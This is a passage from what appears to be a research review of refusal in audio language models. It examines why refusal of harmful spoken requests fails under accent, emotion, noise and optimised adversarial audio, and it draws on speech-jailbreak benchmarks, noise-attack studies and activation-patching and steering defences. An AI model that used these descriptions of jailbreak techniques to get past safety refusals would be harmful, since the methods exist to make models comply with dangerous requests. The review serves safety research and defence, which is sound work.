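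*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) compares Phi-4 with Qwen2-Audio. Phi-4 generally refused more, but its replies to spoken prompts tended to be more toxic than its replies to the same prompts in writing. Qwen2-Audio showed the opposite tendency. The differences were small, and the models differ in many ways besides their safety data, so this is weak evidence about the effect of synthetic training speech.

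OpenAI post-trained GPT-4o on "a diverse set of input voices" so that it would behave the same way whoever was speaking. The company does not specify how many of those voices, if any, made harmful requests. It attributes the model's refusals of most disallowed content to safety training on text, which it found had carried over to audio. OpenAI taught some refusals directly in audio, such as declining to identify a person from their voice, a problem that barely exists in writing. An early version correctly refused 83% of requests to identify a speaker, and the released version correctly refused 98%.

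OpenAI then tested GPT-4o with 27 English voice samples from speakers in many countries and found that its safety behaviour did not vary between voices. It also reports anecdotal evidence that poor recording quality, background noise and echoes made the model less safe. Both findings fit the training-data explanation, which predicts stable behaviour across the kind of variation OpenAI trained on and weaker behaviour elsewhere. But OpenAI gives no numbers for the effect of noise and echoes, which may also have garbled the words.

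It is less clear how the Qwen models learned to refuse. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes post-training on text, visual, audio and mixed conversations, but its account of that training mentions no safety data. The model could still have learned to refuse during one stage, when it wrote replies to a sample of prompts and Qwen Team adjusted its token probabilities to match those of a larger text model. If some of the prompts were harmful, this stage would have passed on the larger model's tendency to refuse.

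Qwen3.5-Omni's training transfers the model's text behavior to speech more directly. After an initial round of training, the model still answered spoken queries substantially worse than written ones. Qwen Team therefore paired each spoken query with its written version, had the model answer the written one, and trained it to give the same answer to the recording. In the formula above, $y$ becomes the model's own reply to the text. If the model refused a written request, that refusal would become the training target for the spoken version. But Qwen Team says the purpose was to improve fluency, reasoning and task completion, and does not specify whether the pairs included harmful requests or what the voices sounded like.

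The claim that refusal training used clean synthetic speech is therefore documented for Phi-4-Multimodal but inferred for the Qwen models. It looks weaker for OpenAI's current GPT-Live models, which had their own safety training.

### Tests on synthetic voices

Researchers face the same shortage of recordings when they build tests. Feng and colleagues used the synthesiser CosyVoice 2, and Wang and colleagues mainly used its successor, CosyVoice3, for *VoxSafeBench*. *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (2024), an early safety test for speech models, uses Google's synthesiser to read 350 harmful questions aloud. In *AOR-Bench*, Yang and colleagues note that researchers had measured excessive refusal in audio by converting text benchmarks directly to speech.

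A good synthesiser helps control an experiment because it can change the emotion while keeping the speaker the same. Wang and colleagues chose CosyVoice3 partly for its speaker similarity, a measure of how closely a copied voice matches the original. It scores 78.0% in Chinese and 71.8% in English, compared with 75.5% and 73.4% for human recordings. The copied voice therefore stays recognisable, but these scores don't measure whether its synthetic anger sounds like a real caller's.

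Wang and colleagues also rewrote or removed requests that were too long, ambiguous or hard to transcribe. That makes the results easier to interpret, but real speakers hesitate, mumble and restart their sentences. If refusal depends on clean input, such a test will overestimate how often a model refuses in ordinary use.

Some evaluations use human voices. In *RedVox* (2026), a study of speech models across languages, participants recorded themselves reading harmful content. Reading a script is different from making a request in anger or in a hurry. OpenAI's outside testers held live conversations with GPT-4o through its phone app, but OpenAI's published refusal rates for disallowed content come from requests in synthesised speech. Few evaluations measure how reliably models refuse spontaneous speech.

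### Teaching refusal with synthetic speech

If missing audio data causes the failures, adding some should reduce them. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, fine-tuned three generations of Qwen speech models on 700 harmful and 700 harmless spoken questions. GPT-4-Turbo produced the harmless questions by changing one to three words in each harmful one, so the models had to learn from a question's meaning rather than react to an alarming topic.

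The method works on the final activation, which determines the first word of the reply, typically "I" when these models refuse. The researchers recorded this activation for the harmful questions with a written note telling the model to refuse, and for the harmless questions without the note. The average difference, $\Delta$, shows roughly how the activation changes when the model is about to refuse, but it also includes leftover differences in meaning between the two sets of questions.

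To remove some of these, the researchers looked at how each component of $\Delta$ affects the score for "I":

$$\Delta z_{\text{I}} = \sum_p w_p\,\Delta_p$$

Here $w_p$ is the weight the model gives to component $p$ when it computes that score. Yang and colleagues kept the components with the largest products $w_p\Delta_p$ and set the rest to zero. For example, if three components have weights (2, −1, 1) and differences (1, 0.5, 0.5), the products are 2, −0.5 and 0.5. Keeping the two components with positive products gives the vector $\mathbf{s}$ = (1, 0, 0.5), which raises the score for "I" by 2.5.

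Training then moves the activation of every harmful question by $+\mathbf{s}$ and of every harmless question by $-\mathbf{s}$. Unlike steering, this changes the model's parameters, and a penalty discourages large changes.

The table shows percentages before and after training. The first three results columns show the percentage of harmful questions that received harmful answers, and the last shows the percentage of harmless questions that were refused. Qwen-Audio does not accept speech without accompanying text.

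| Model | Speech with written instruction | Speech only | Text only | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 56.7 → 7.5 | – | 19.5 → 0.5 | 1.1 → 2.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 28.1 → 5.9 | 6.2 → 2.4 | 10.9 → 2.8 | 1.3 → 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 10.0 → 2.1 | 8.6 → 1.7 | 13.1 → 2.7 | 1.7 → 2.2 |

Wrongful refusals rose by 1.37, 0.75 and 0.51 percentage points, an average of 0.88. These increases are small compared with the large falls in harmful answers, although Qwen-Audio's rate of wrongful refusal more than doubled from its low starting point.

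These results show that spoken training data can repair refusal of harmful questions asked in plain speech, but not whether the repair holds when the delivery changes. The researchers picked a random US English voice from Google's synthesiser for each question, so the model heard several speakers, but the paper describes no variation in accent, emotion or background noise. The test, taken from an earlier project by the same four researchers, *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, also used Google's synthesiser, so the training and test speech came from the same source.

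The text-only column counts somewhat against the idea that refusal stays tied to the sound of the training data. The models were trained on spoken questions, but they also gave far fewer harmful answers to written ones. If refusal learned from synthetic voices carries over to text, which has no sound, it might well carry over to an angry voice. It might not, though, because an angry voice could shift the activation in a way that text does not.

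A comparison in the same paper suggests that the effect of spoken safety data depends on more than its amount. Ordinary imitation training on 1,400 spoken questions with full replies made two of the models give harmful answers more often. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate rose from 10.0% to 34.0% for speech with a written instruction, and Qwen2-Audio's rose from 6.2% to 19.8% for speech alone. Training only the first word of the reply instead, on the rewritten question pairs, gave rates of 2.2% and 1.3%. All the voices came from Google's synthesiser, so the difference must come from the choice of questions and training targets.

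Replacing the rewritten harmless questions with random ones, while still training only the first word, raised wrongful refusals by a further 6.2 points on average.

### Adding accents, emotions and noise

Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) used much more varied training speech in *Protect*, but they used it to train a guardrail, a separate classifier that checks a model's inputs or outputs, rather than to teach a speech model to refuse. The guardrail labels text, images and audio as acceptable or not in four categories: toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection (text written to override a model's instructions).

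The team used CosyVoice 2 to turn their written examples into speech, with about 200 clips of real speakers as references. They systematically varied emotion, speaking rate, accent and style, then added background sounds such as café chatter, traffic and office ventilation to some clips. This produced nearly 40,000 training clips. Every clip kept the label of its source text, which taught the classifier that delivery never changes the label. That suits the aim of making the classifier robust to delivery, but fits less well with the team's other stated aim of learning from tone and emotion that a transcript would lose.

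The table compares the base model, Google's Gemma 3n, with the version trained to output only a label. The scores are F1 for detecting violations. F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that were correct (100 is perfect).

| Category | Text, before → after | Speech, before → after | Text minus speech, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 72.3 → 82.7 | 58.9 → 76.7 | 13.4 → 6.1 |
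| Sexism | 87.1 → 92.7 | 85.4 → 91.8 | 1.7 → 0.9 |
| Privacy | 65.2 → 69.3 | 50.5 → 60.4 | 14.7 → 8.9 |
| Prompt injection | 90.1 → 96.6 | 86.1 → 95.0 | 4.0 → 1.6 |

Results improved more on speech than on text in every category. But Avinash and colleagues did not train a second classifier on clean recordings of the same examples, so the gain could come from training on speech of any kind. They also didn't break the results down by accent, emotion or noise, and they compared their system with rival guardrails only on text.

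Another of the paper's variants was trained on the same recordings but had to explain each label as well as give it. Its privacy score rose from 65.2 to 74.7 on text but only from 50.5 to 50.9 on speech. Changing the required output was enough to remove nearly all the benefit for speech in that category, so the table can establish little about varied speech.

### Models that refuse well anyway

Qwen2.5-Omni is the hardest model to reconcile with the training-data explanation. It refused nearly every request in the emotion study, and Qwen Team reports similar results on a spoken version of AdvBench, where Qwen2.5-Omni scored 99.2 out of 100 and the standard version of Qwen3-Omni scored 99.3. On the same test, GPT-4o-Audio scored 98.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.1. The account of Qwen3-Omni's post-training mentions no safety data.

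Alibaba may have used spoken safety data without reporting it. Technical reports leave out a lot, so outsiders cannot rule this out. But an explanation is very hard to test if it depends on unreported data whenever a model does well and on missing data whenever one does badly.

AdvBench's blatant requests may also have been too easy to refuse to reveal a weakness. The original Qwen2.5-Omni did worse on the questions that Yang and colleagues used. It gave harmful answers to 8.6% of them in speech and 13.1% in writing, so the weakness was not specific to audio. Nobody has published results for angry or noisy versions of those questions.

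Refusal across different voices may depend on the variety of voices in a model's general audio training, rather than in its refusal data. If a model has learned from a wide range of voices to treat speech much like its transcript, its text refusals will cover those voices even without spoken refusals in the training data. OpenAI's finding that GPT-4o's text safety training carried over to audio is consistent with this, although the company also trained the model on diverse voices.

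Two older Qwen models show that a speech model's safety depends on more than its text backbone. *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* lists Qwen-7B-Chat as the backbone of both Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, but Qwen-Audio gave harmful answers about twice as often when given speech with a written instruction (56.7% compared with 28.1%). Later training made the difference, possibly through safety data or a better match between speech and text.

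A lack of spoken refusal examples in training may contribute to failures in some models, but it probably doesn't cause them by itself. If Qwen2.5-Omni had little spoken safety data, then a model can refuse harmful spoken requests without much of it when its speech and text representations match well enough.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would train two identical copies of a speech model on the same harmful and harmless requests, with the same target replies and number of recordings. One copy would be trained only on clean synthetic speech, and the other on speech with a range of accents, speeds and emotions. Researchers would then test both on kinds of delivery that were in neither copy's safety training, including recordings of real people.

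Let $H$ be the harmful-answer rate. The benefit of varied training is the reduction in the delivery effect:

$$B = \big(H^{\text{clean}}_{\text{new}} - H^{\text{clean}}_{\text{plain}}\big) - \big(H^{\text{varied}}_{\text{new}} - H^{\text{varied}}_{\text{plain}}\big)$$

Suppose the copy trained on clean speech gives harmful answers to 2% of plain requests and 12% of those in a new delivery, while the other copy gives them to 2% and 5%. The rates rise by 10 and 3 points, so $B$ is 7 points. If the other copy refused everything, $B$ would rise to 10, so the test must also include harmless requests in the same deliveries.

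The case of Qwen2.5-Omni suggests adding a third copy, trained on clean speech for refusals and varied speech for harmless conversations. If it did as well as the copy trained on varied refusals, developers could rely on general audio training instead of recording or synthesising harmful requests in every kind of voice. The experiment would need little computing time, since Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning took about 35 minutes on two graphics processors.

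No published study appears to have made this comparison. The closest result is in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), which mainly studies how training on harmless speech can erode refusal. In one exploratory test, the researchers fine-tuned Kimi-Audio on harmless spoken questions, chosen for being close in meaning to harmful ones. They did this with clean recordings, with café noise and with traffic noise, then measured how often harmful AdvBench requests succeeded.

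| Training speech | Success rate of harmful requests (%) |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4.6 |
| Clean | 87.1 |
| Traffic noise | 18.5 |
| Café noise | 1.0 |

This training taught the model to answer rather than refuse, but the sound of the training speech still greatly affected how much it carried over to harmful requests. The researchers suggest that café noise, which contains many voices, made the training speech unlike the single synthetic voice of the harmful requests, while traffic noise preserved the similarity. If they are right, what a model learns about when to answer can stay tied to a particular kind of sound, and the same might be true of what it learns about when to refuse.

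The noise may instead have made the questions harder to understand, so the model learned less from them overall. Testing the café-trained model on harmful requests with café noise would help tell these explanations apart. If its willingness to answer is tied to that sound, it should fail to refuse these requests much more often than clean ones.

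## Do changes in sound move the model's internal representation of the request?

The café-noise result hints that the same words can reach the backbone as different vectors depending on how they sound. Representation drift explains failed refusals this way: editing the speech moves the vectors, and that movement causes the failure. There is good evidence that the vectors move, but it is much harder to establish that the movement causes the failure, because a vector can move a long way without changing what the model does.

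### What a speech recogniser keeps

Whisper's encoder keeps information about background sound as well as the pitch and energy that Billa recovered from it. In *Whisper-AT*, Gong, Khurana and colleagues (2023) froze the encoder, fed it recordings of 50 kinds of environmental sound, and trained a simple classifier on the resulting vectors. Using only the last layer, the classifier identified the sound correctly 87% of the time. Other recognisers lost this information in their deeper layers and transcribed noisy speech less accurately than Whisper.

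Gong and colleagues conclude that Whisper encodes the type of noise and then uses that information to transcribe the words. In support, they found that Whisper generally transcribed speech more accurately over sounds that were easy to identify from its internal vectors. Some of these sounds still spoiled the transcript, probably because they overlapped too heavily with the speech.

A recogniser can transcribe correctly from shifted vectors because its next stage responds only to some changes in them. Suppose that stage scores a word as $s = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{e} + b$, where $\mathbf{e}$ is the encoder's vector and $\mathbf{w}$ a list of weights. If an edit changes $\mathbf{e}$ to $\mathbf{e}'$, the score changes by

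$$\Delta s = \mathbf{w} \cdot (\mathbf{e}' - \mathbf{e})$$

This is zero whenever the shift is at right angles to $\mathbf{w}$. A real recogniser is more complicated, but each vector in Whisper's large version has 1,280 components, so it can hold plenty of information about the voice and the background that barely affects the transcribed words.

In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) probed the Whisper encoder that Qwen2-Audio also uses. Their best probes identified a speaker's gender with 94.6% accuracy and which of four English accents the speaker had with 97.0% accuracy. They distinguished clean recordings from noisy or otherwise difficult ones with 90.0% accuracy.

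Whisper's encoder also preserves speaking style, which becomes easier to identify in later layers, as the representation gets closer to the words. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of people saying the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispered, and tested each probe on a speaker it had not been trained on. Accuracy rose from about 51% at the encoder's first layer to 83% at its last, while guessing would give 14%.

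### Measuring drift

To measure drift, researchers compare the vectors for a clean clip and an edited clip of the same sentence. A faster clip produces fewer vectors, so the usual first step is to average each clip's vectors into one, at the cost of losing their timing. Kovalev and Manocha (2026), in *Quieter Than the Room*, then take the cosine distance between the averages:

$$d(\mathbf{e}, \mathbf{e}') = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{e}'}{\lVert \mathbf{e} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{e}' \rVert}$$

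The distance is zero when the two vectors point the same way. Other researchers use the ordinary straight-line distance, $\lVert \mathbf{e}' - \mathbf{e} \rVert$.

Encoders differ in how widely they spread their vectors, so Kovalev and Manocha compared each cosine distance with the distance between two takes of one sentence by the same actor in the same neutral delivery. The largest shift from changing the delivery was 6.5 to 8.2 times that distance, depending on the encoder, and the most distant pair always included strongly fearful speech. Steady noise quieter than the room noise already in the recording could move Whisper's vectors as far as a second take did.

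Noise also changes the vectors for words it does not overlap. When Kovalev and Manocha added noise only to the pauses, the vectors for the surrounding speech also shifted, because an encoder combines information from different points in the audio.

These results support the first claim, at least for encoders. For the second, Kovalev and Manocha measured the effect of noise on transcription, recognising what a speaker wants, verifying the speaker's identity and recognising emotion. Among sounds that ran through the whole recording, those that caused more drift also reduced performance more, with average rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.88.

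This pattern did not hold when sounds moved from the words to the pauses. At one moderate noise level, continuous sounds raised the share of misrecognised words by 5.6 percentage points when they overlapped the speech and by 0.5 points when they fell in the pauses, but the sounds in the pauses caused more drift.

The same mismatch could arise with refusal. In the invented example from the first section, the change of accent caused more drift than the angry voice by both measures (its cosine distance was 0.11, compared with 0.05), but only the angry voice stopped the model from refusing. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) suggests that emotional speech shifts Qwen2-Audio's activations away from the refusal direction, but only as a hypothesis for further work.

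### The layer plots in Jailbreak-AudioBench

Cheng and colleagues looked for drift in the internal representations of three complete speech models, chosen because they differed in robustness to edited speech. Qwen2-Audio was highly robust, MiniCPM-o moderately robust and SALMONN 7B vulnerable. For the openly harmful requests, they extracted vectors from each model's encoder and from several layers of its backbone. They then plotted each recording as a dot, coloured by the type of edit, using t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions.

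In all three encoders, the dots clustered by edit rather than by what the speaker asked for. In Qwen2-Audio's backbone, the dots had regrouped by meaning by layer 8, and by layer 31 the edited recordings lay close around the originals. In MiniCPM-o's backbone, the dots began to regroup earlier but never finished, and were still somewhat scattered at layer 27. In SALMONN 7B's backbone, the edits stayed in separate clusters through layer 31. Plots for each kind of edit, and plots made with a similar method called UMAP, showed the same patterns.

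Cheng and colleagues infer that Qwen2-Audio is robust because it normalises edited speech, and that SALMONN 7B is vulnerable because it does not. The order of the three models fits this explanation, but they would line up this way one time in six even if separation had nothing to do with robustness. The models also differ in many other ways. In the emotion study, SALMONN 7B failed to refuse about 20% of written requests, compared with about 1% for the other two, a difference that sound cannot explain. If a model's refusal is weaker to begin with, a small change may be enough to make it comply.

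The match also depends on how one measures robustness. The table shows the average change in harmful answers to openly harmful requests across all 20 edits, first using signed changes and then using absolute values.

| Model | Edits separate in the final plot? | Average change (points) | Average size of change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | Hardly | −4.1 | 4.2 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | Partly | +0.4 | 2.9 |
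| SALMONN 7B | Clearly | +4.8 | 13.3 |

Ranking the models by the signed change in their rate of harmful answers gives the same order as the plots. If only the size of the change counts, Qwen2-Audio changed more than MiniCPM-o, even though its edited recordings looked the most thoroughly normalised. Crowd noise cut Qwen2-Audio's rate almost in half, from 16.8% to 9.1%, but its answers should have stayed about the same if its backbone had removed the edits. Misheard words may account for some of the drop.

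For SALMONN 7B, the plots show clear clusters for every kind of edit, but 16 of the 20 edits raised the model's harmful-answer rate and four lowered it, three of those four by at least 25 points. Separation may therefore indicate that an edit will have some effect on this model, but not whether it will lead to more harmful answers or fewer.

### What a t-SNE plot preserves

t-SNE tries to keep neighbours together. It first converts the distances from each point $i$ into probabilities of being its neighbour:

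$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between points $i$ and $j$, and $\sigma_i$ sets how far the neighbourhood of point $i$ extends. The method then arranges dots on the page so that their neighbour probabilities match those of the original points as closely as possible.

Adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change a t-SNE plot. The constant multiplies the numerator and each term of the denominator by the same factor in the fraction t-SNE uses to turn distances into similarities, so it cancels. Suppose recordings with the same edit are 1 unit apart and recordings with different edits are 2 units apart. Adding 100 to the squared distances makes them 10.05 and 10.20 units apart. Both datasets give the same plot, although recordings with different edits are 100% farther apart than recordings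 with the same edit in the first and only about 1.5% farther apart in the second.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that a perfectly clustered t-SNE plot can come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters. It also shows that adding a single point to the data can make two real clusters disappear from the plot. The clear clusters in the SALMONN 7B plot could therefore reflect small differences, and the mixing in the Qwen2-Audio plot could hide substantial ones.

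The UMAP plots are weaker confirmation than they seem, because *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists exaggerated differences between clusters as a known fault of both methods. Biologists use such plots heavily and disagree about how much the distortion matters. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that reducing hundreds of dimensions to two distorts data so badly that the plots are counterproductive for exploring it. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that the plots don't preserve distances but can still preserve useful information about neighbours and classes.

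On Lause and colleagues' view, the Jailbreak-AudioBench plots show that a recording's neighbours in SALMONN 7B's last layer tend to share its edit, while in Qwen2-Audio's they tend to share its meaning. But the plots only compare the effect of an edit with the effect of changing the request. A model that represented the meaning of requests poorly would also group recordings by edit, even if the edits moved its vectors very little.

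There is also direct evidence that Qwen2-Audio retains information about how speech is delivered. Koduru and colleagues could identify speaking style with 78% to 80% accuracy at every layer of its backbone. They used human recordings in different styles, while the earlier result came from edited synthetic speech, so the two do not strictly contradict each other. But mixed dots in a plot are clearly poor evidence that the information has gone.

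Koduru and colleagues also compared the vectors for different styles using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two sets of vectors are arranged. In Whisper the scores stayed between 0.92 and 1.00, although a probe could easily tell the styles apart. Both can be true because CKA ignores any shift that is the same for every sentence. If whispering added the same vector to every clip, the score would be exactly 1. In Qwen2-Audio, the score fell from about 0.95 to 0.60 at the projector and dropped further in the backbone, so by then the effect of style on a vector depended on the sentence.

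The main question could be tested without plots, using the 49,940 edited recordings of openly harmful requests in Jailbreak-AudioBench, each of which has an unedited version. For a single model, one could measure how far each edit moves the request in the full representation space, then check whether the requests that moved furthest were the ones that went from refusal to a harmful answer. Comparing requests within one model would avoid most of the differences between models that confound a comparison of three.

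### Where delivery fades and meaning forms

In *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, Yang and colleagues analysed the 28 backbone layers of Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio in five ways. The first two used the probes already described, one set for the speaker's attributes (strongest in layers 0 to 6) and one for the meaning of a command (from layer 7). The command probes, which they trained and tested on different wording, became less accurate again from layer 15.

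The third compared commands that use nearly the same words but mean the opposite, such as turning a bathroom light on or off. At each layer $l$, Yang and colleagues calculated

$$\Delta^{(l)} = C^{(l)}_{\text{same}} - C^{(l)}_{\text{opposite}}$$

where each $C$ is an average cosine similarity, between recordings with the same intent or with opposite intents. A large $\Delta$ means that the layer separates recordings by meaning despite the shared words. It leapt at layer 7 and stayed high until layer 14.

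The fourth analysis is the most relevant to drift. A synthetic voice gave its age as six, seven, 29 or 30, then asked questions that are safe for adults but risky for children. The vectors for a stated age of six and a stated age of 30 moved apart from layer 7 to layer 14, so stating an age changed how the model represented the question. Yang and colleagues then had child and adult voices ask the same questions without mentioning age. The vectors for the two kinds of voice became more alike across the same layers, so sounding like a child had less and less effect on the representation.

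The fifth decoded each layer's activation as though it were the final output. The word the model eventually chose appeared reliably from about layer 21 onward, so the last layers seem to be preparing the reply.

Together, the analyses place delivery mainly in layers 0 to 6 and meaning in layers 7 to 14. In these two models, drift caused by a speaker's age shrinks in the layers that represent meaning. If refusal depends on that meaning, the shrinkage should protect refusal, which would fit Qwen2.5-Omni's steady refusals across emotional voices. The same explanation would predict less shrinkage in MiniCPM-o when the speaker is very angry. Yang and colleagues did not test MiniCPM-o, and their safety questions were about children's accidents rather than requests that a model should refuse from anyone.

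Some information about delivery still reaches the later layers. To check their layer ranges, Yang and colleagues trained different parts of each model to take the speaker into account. They scored replies from −1 (suited to the wrong kind of speaker) to 1 (suited to the right one). Training only layers 15 to 27 raised Qwen2.5-Omni's score for age from 0.01 to 0.75. Those layers can only use what earlier ones pass on, so information about age must have reached layer 15. The same training barely changed the score for emotion, and it failed for age, gender and emotion in Kimi-Audio.

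Other probes could still detect delivery well past layer 7. Yang and colleagues' accuracy was close to chance at the end of Qwen2.5-Omni, but Koduru and colleagues still identified speaking style there 74% of the time, down from 81% at the projector. Koduru and colleagues had recordings of each sentence in several styles, including acoustically extreme ones such as whispering and laughter, while Yang and colleagues trained on only 100 samples per attribute. Either difference could help explain the gap. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) also found that features of a voice fade at different rates, even within one model. Speaker identity became much harder to read in later layers, while the speaker's sex remained easy to read through the last one.

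A model can also carry information about delivery without that information weakening its refusals. When Koduru and colleagues asked models to describe the speaker's tone, Qwen2-Audio was right only 19.7% of the time, against 14.3% for guessing, and its descriptions mostly followed the words. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 53.7% and recognised 94% of whispers, yet it refused nearly every request in the emotion study.

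Removing that sensitivity altogether would also be unwise. Qwen2.5-Omni adapted its answer for a child on 7% of the risky questions before Yang and colleagues trained layers 0 to 14 to use information about the speaker, and on 97% afterwards. A defence that hid all differences between voices from the backbone would prevent this adaptation.

### Repairing disturbed activations

If drift in the model's internal representation of a request causes refusal to fail, reversing the drift should restore refusal. The closest tests of this use noise that researchers optimise against a particular model until it complies. Such noise differs greatly from an angry voice or a noisy street because researchers tune it to produce the shift that most weakens refusal.

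In *Rebellion*, Huang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2-Audio safety training, then compared its activations for plain requests and for requests attacked with optimised noise. The noise moved the activations only slightly, but the share of requests for which "Sure" was the most likely first word rose from zero to at least 74%. A small shift in activations can therefore accompany a large change in behaviour if it is in a damaging direction.

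Huang and colleagues conjecture that the drift causes the failure. They trained another copy of the model to give safe replies even under the worst internal disturbance of a fixed size:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\lVert \boldsymbol{\epsilon} \rVert \le \rho}\; \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}}(\theta, \boldsymbol{\epsilon}) + (1 - \alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}(\theta)$$

The disturbance $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ can be no larger than $\rho$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to safety. Harmful answers to the noisy requests fell from 26.3% with ordinary safety training to 1.3%.

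The same training cut harmful answers to reworded requests from 50.6% to zero, so its benefit is not limited to changes in sound. It also may not work by resisting drift. Under the strongest attack, 65% of the model's replies still began with "Sure", but only 32.5% were harmful, because the model often refused later in the reply.

Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT*, intervened on the activations themselves. Their optimised noise made Qwen2-Audio comply with 79.5% of 246 harmful questions on average across three synthetic voices. For every neuron (a single unit within a layer), they measured how much the noise changed its activity over the $L$ positions in the recording:

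$$\Delta A_i = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{n=1}^{L} \big| A_i^{\text{noisy}}(n) - A_i^{\text{clean}}(n) \big|$$

They ranked the neurons by this number and replaced the activity of the most disturbed ones with the values from the clean recording, a technique called activation patching. They did this separately in the encoder and the backbone.

Without a repair, 20.5% of replies to attacked recordings counted as safe. The best repairs raised this to about 99%. Patching the most disturbed 5% of neurons in the backbone was enough for a high rate of safe replies, and the model's usefulness on ordinary audio stayed at 6.8 on a ten-point scale.

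This is causal evidence that the noise did its damage through activations, since restoring a small share of them largely undid it. But in the same study, setting the disturbed neurons to zero or adding a constant to them also worked well in the backbone, though neither restores the clean values. Optimised noise may depend on a precise pattern of activity that almost any interference breaks. If so, the success of patching is weaker evidence about drift in general.

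Djanibekov and colleagues searched replies for compliant or harmful phrases, so irrelevant or meaningless replies also counted as safe, not just refusals. Adding a constant in the encoder produced a high safety score, but the model then got 86% of words wrong on ordinary speech, so it was unlikely to understand harmful questions well enough to answer them.

The random-noise control is the biggest obstacle to applying the patching result to changes in delivery. The noise produced no harmful compliance in either Qwen2-Audio or the second model, LLaMA-Omni, so patching had no failures to correct. The study therefore cannot show whether patching restores refusal after an ordinary change in sound.

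MiniCPM-o's response to strong anger would be a better case, since its harmful answers rose there as well as its non-refusals. Researchers could patch activations from the plain recording into the angry one to see whether refusal returns, then patch in the other direction to see whether refusal fails. This is harder than in *SPIRIT*, where added noise leaves every word in place, so each position in the noisy clip matches the same position in the clean one. An angry speaker stretches some words and shortens others, so researchers would have to align the two recordings first or patch only the positions after the speech ends.

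## Does speech activate the refusal direction more weakly than text?

In the earlier example of an accent and an angry voice, a shift weakened refusal only as far as it pointed against the refusal direction. In general, if an edit changes the activation from $\mathbf{h}$ to $\mathbf{h} + \boldsymbol{\delta}$, the projection onto the refusal direction becomes

$$p(\mathbf{h} + \boldsymbol{\delta}) = p(\mathbf{h}) + \boldsymbol{\delta} \cdot \mathbf{r}$$

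Only $\boldsymbol{\delta} \cdot \mathbf{r}$, the component of the drift along the refusal direction, changes the projection. Suppose the model refuses whenever the projection is above a threshold $\tau$. A harmful request then has a margin of $p(\mathbf{h}) - \tau$, and refusal fails when the drift lowers the projection by more than this margin.

In the invented model used earlier, $\mathbf{r}$ is (0.6, 0.8) and the threshold is 4.3. Suppose a harmful request has activation (6, 4) in writing and (6, 3) in plain speech, which gives projections of 6.8 and 6.0. Background noise shifts the spoken request by (−8, 6), which has length 10 but is at right angles to $\mathbf{r}$, so the projection stays at 6.0 and the model still refuses. A hurried voice shifts it by a length of just 2, (−1.2, −1.6), but directly against $\mathbf{r}$, so the projection drops to 4.0 and the model answers.

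The written request was 2.5 above the threshold. Plain speech removed 0.8 of that margin, and the hurried voice removed another 2.0, enough to take the request below the threshold. The same 2.0 shift would leave the written request at 4.8, still above the threshold. A weak link between audio and refusal can therefore combine with drift to cause a failure that neither would cause alone.

A shift in activations that is unrelated to refusal should rarely point along $\mathbf{r}$. Qwen2-Audio's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and a shift of length $L$ in a random direction typically has a component of about $L/\sqrt{4096}$, or $L/64$, along any fixed direction. A random shift would therefore need a length of about 128 to lower the projection onto $\mathbf{r}$ by 2.0. This is only a rough baseline, because real activations vary much more along some directions than others. But if a short shift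 defeats refusal, its alignment with $\mathbf{r}$ is probably not a coincidence.

The formula describes only one layer, and later layers may turn a shift perpendicular to the refusal direction into one that affects refusal. A single direction may also be too few to describe refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that even five dimensions did not fully capture refusal in two text models, although it covered refusals in general, not only those made for safety reasons.

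### Steering with vectors taken from speech

Most of the evidence compares speech or images with text, rather than different ways of delivering the same speech. The main study of speech is *SARSteer*, in which Lin and colleagues tried to strengthen refusal by adding vectors to a model's activations. They used a synthesiser to read harmful questions aloud and a language model to rewrite each question as a harmless one with similar wording. For example, a question about faking a bank statement became one about obtaining an official statement.

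From 100 such pairs of recordings, they computed two vectors at each layer:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{safe}} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} \qquad\qquad \mathbf{v}_{\text{refuse}} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{refused}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{answered}}$$

The averages in $\mathbf{v}_{\text{refuse}}$ cover only harmful questions, grouped by whether the model refused them. The researchers added one of the two vectors, scaled by 0.1, to the activations as the model generated its reply. They compared both vectors with their own method, SARSteer, which derives its vector from a written refusal. The table shows what percentage of 250 other harmful spoken questions received harmful answers.

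| Model | No steering | $\mathbf{v}_{\text{safe}}$ from speech | $\mathbf{v}_{\text{refuse}}$ from speech | SARSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6 | 84.0 | 90.8 | 10.8 |
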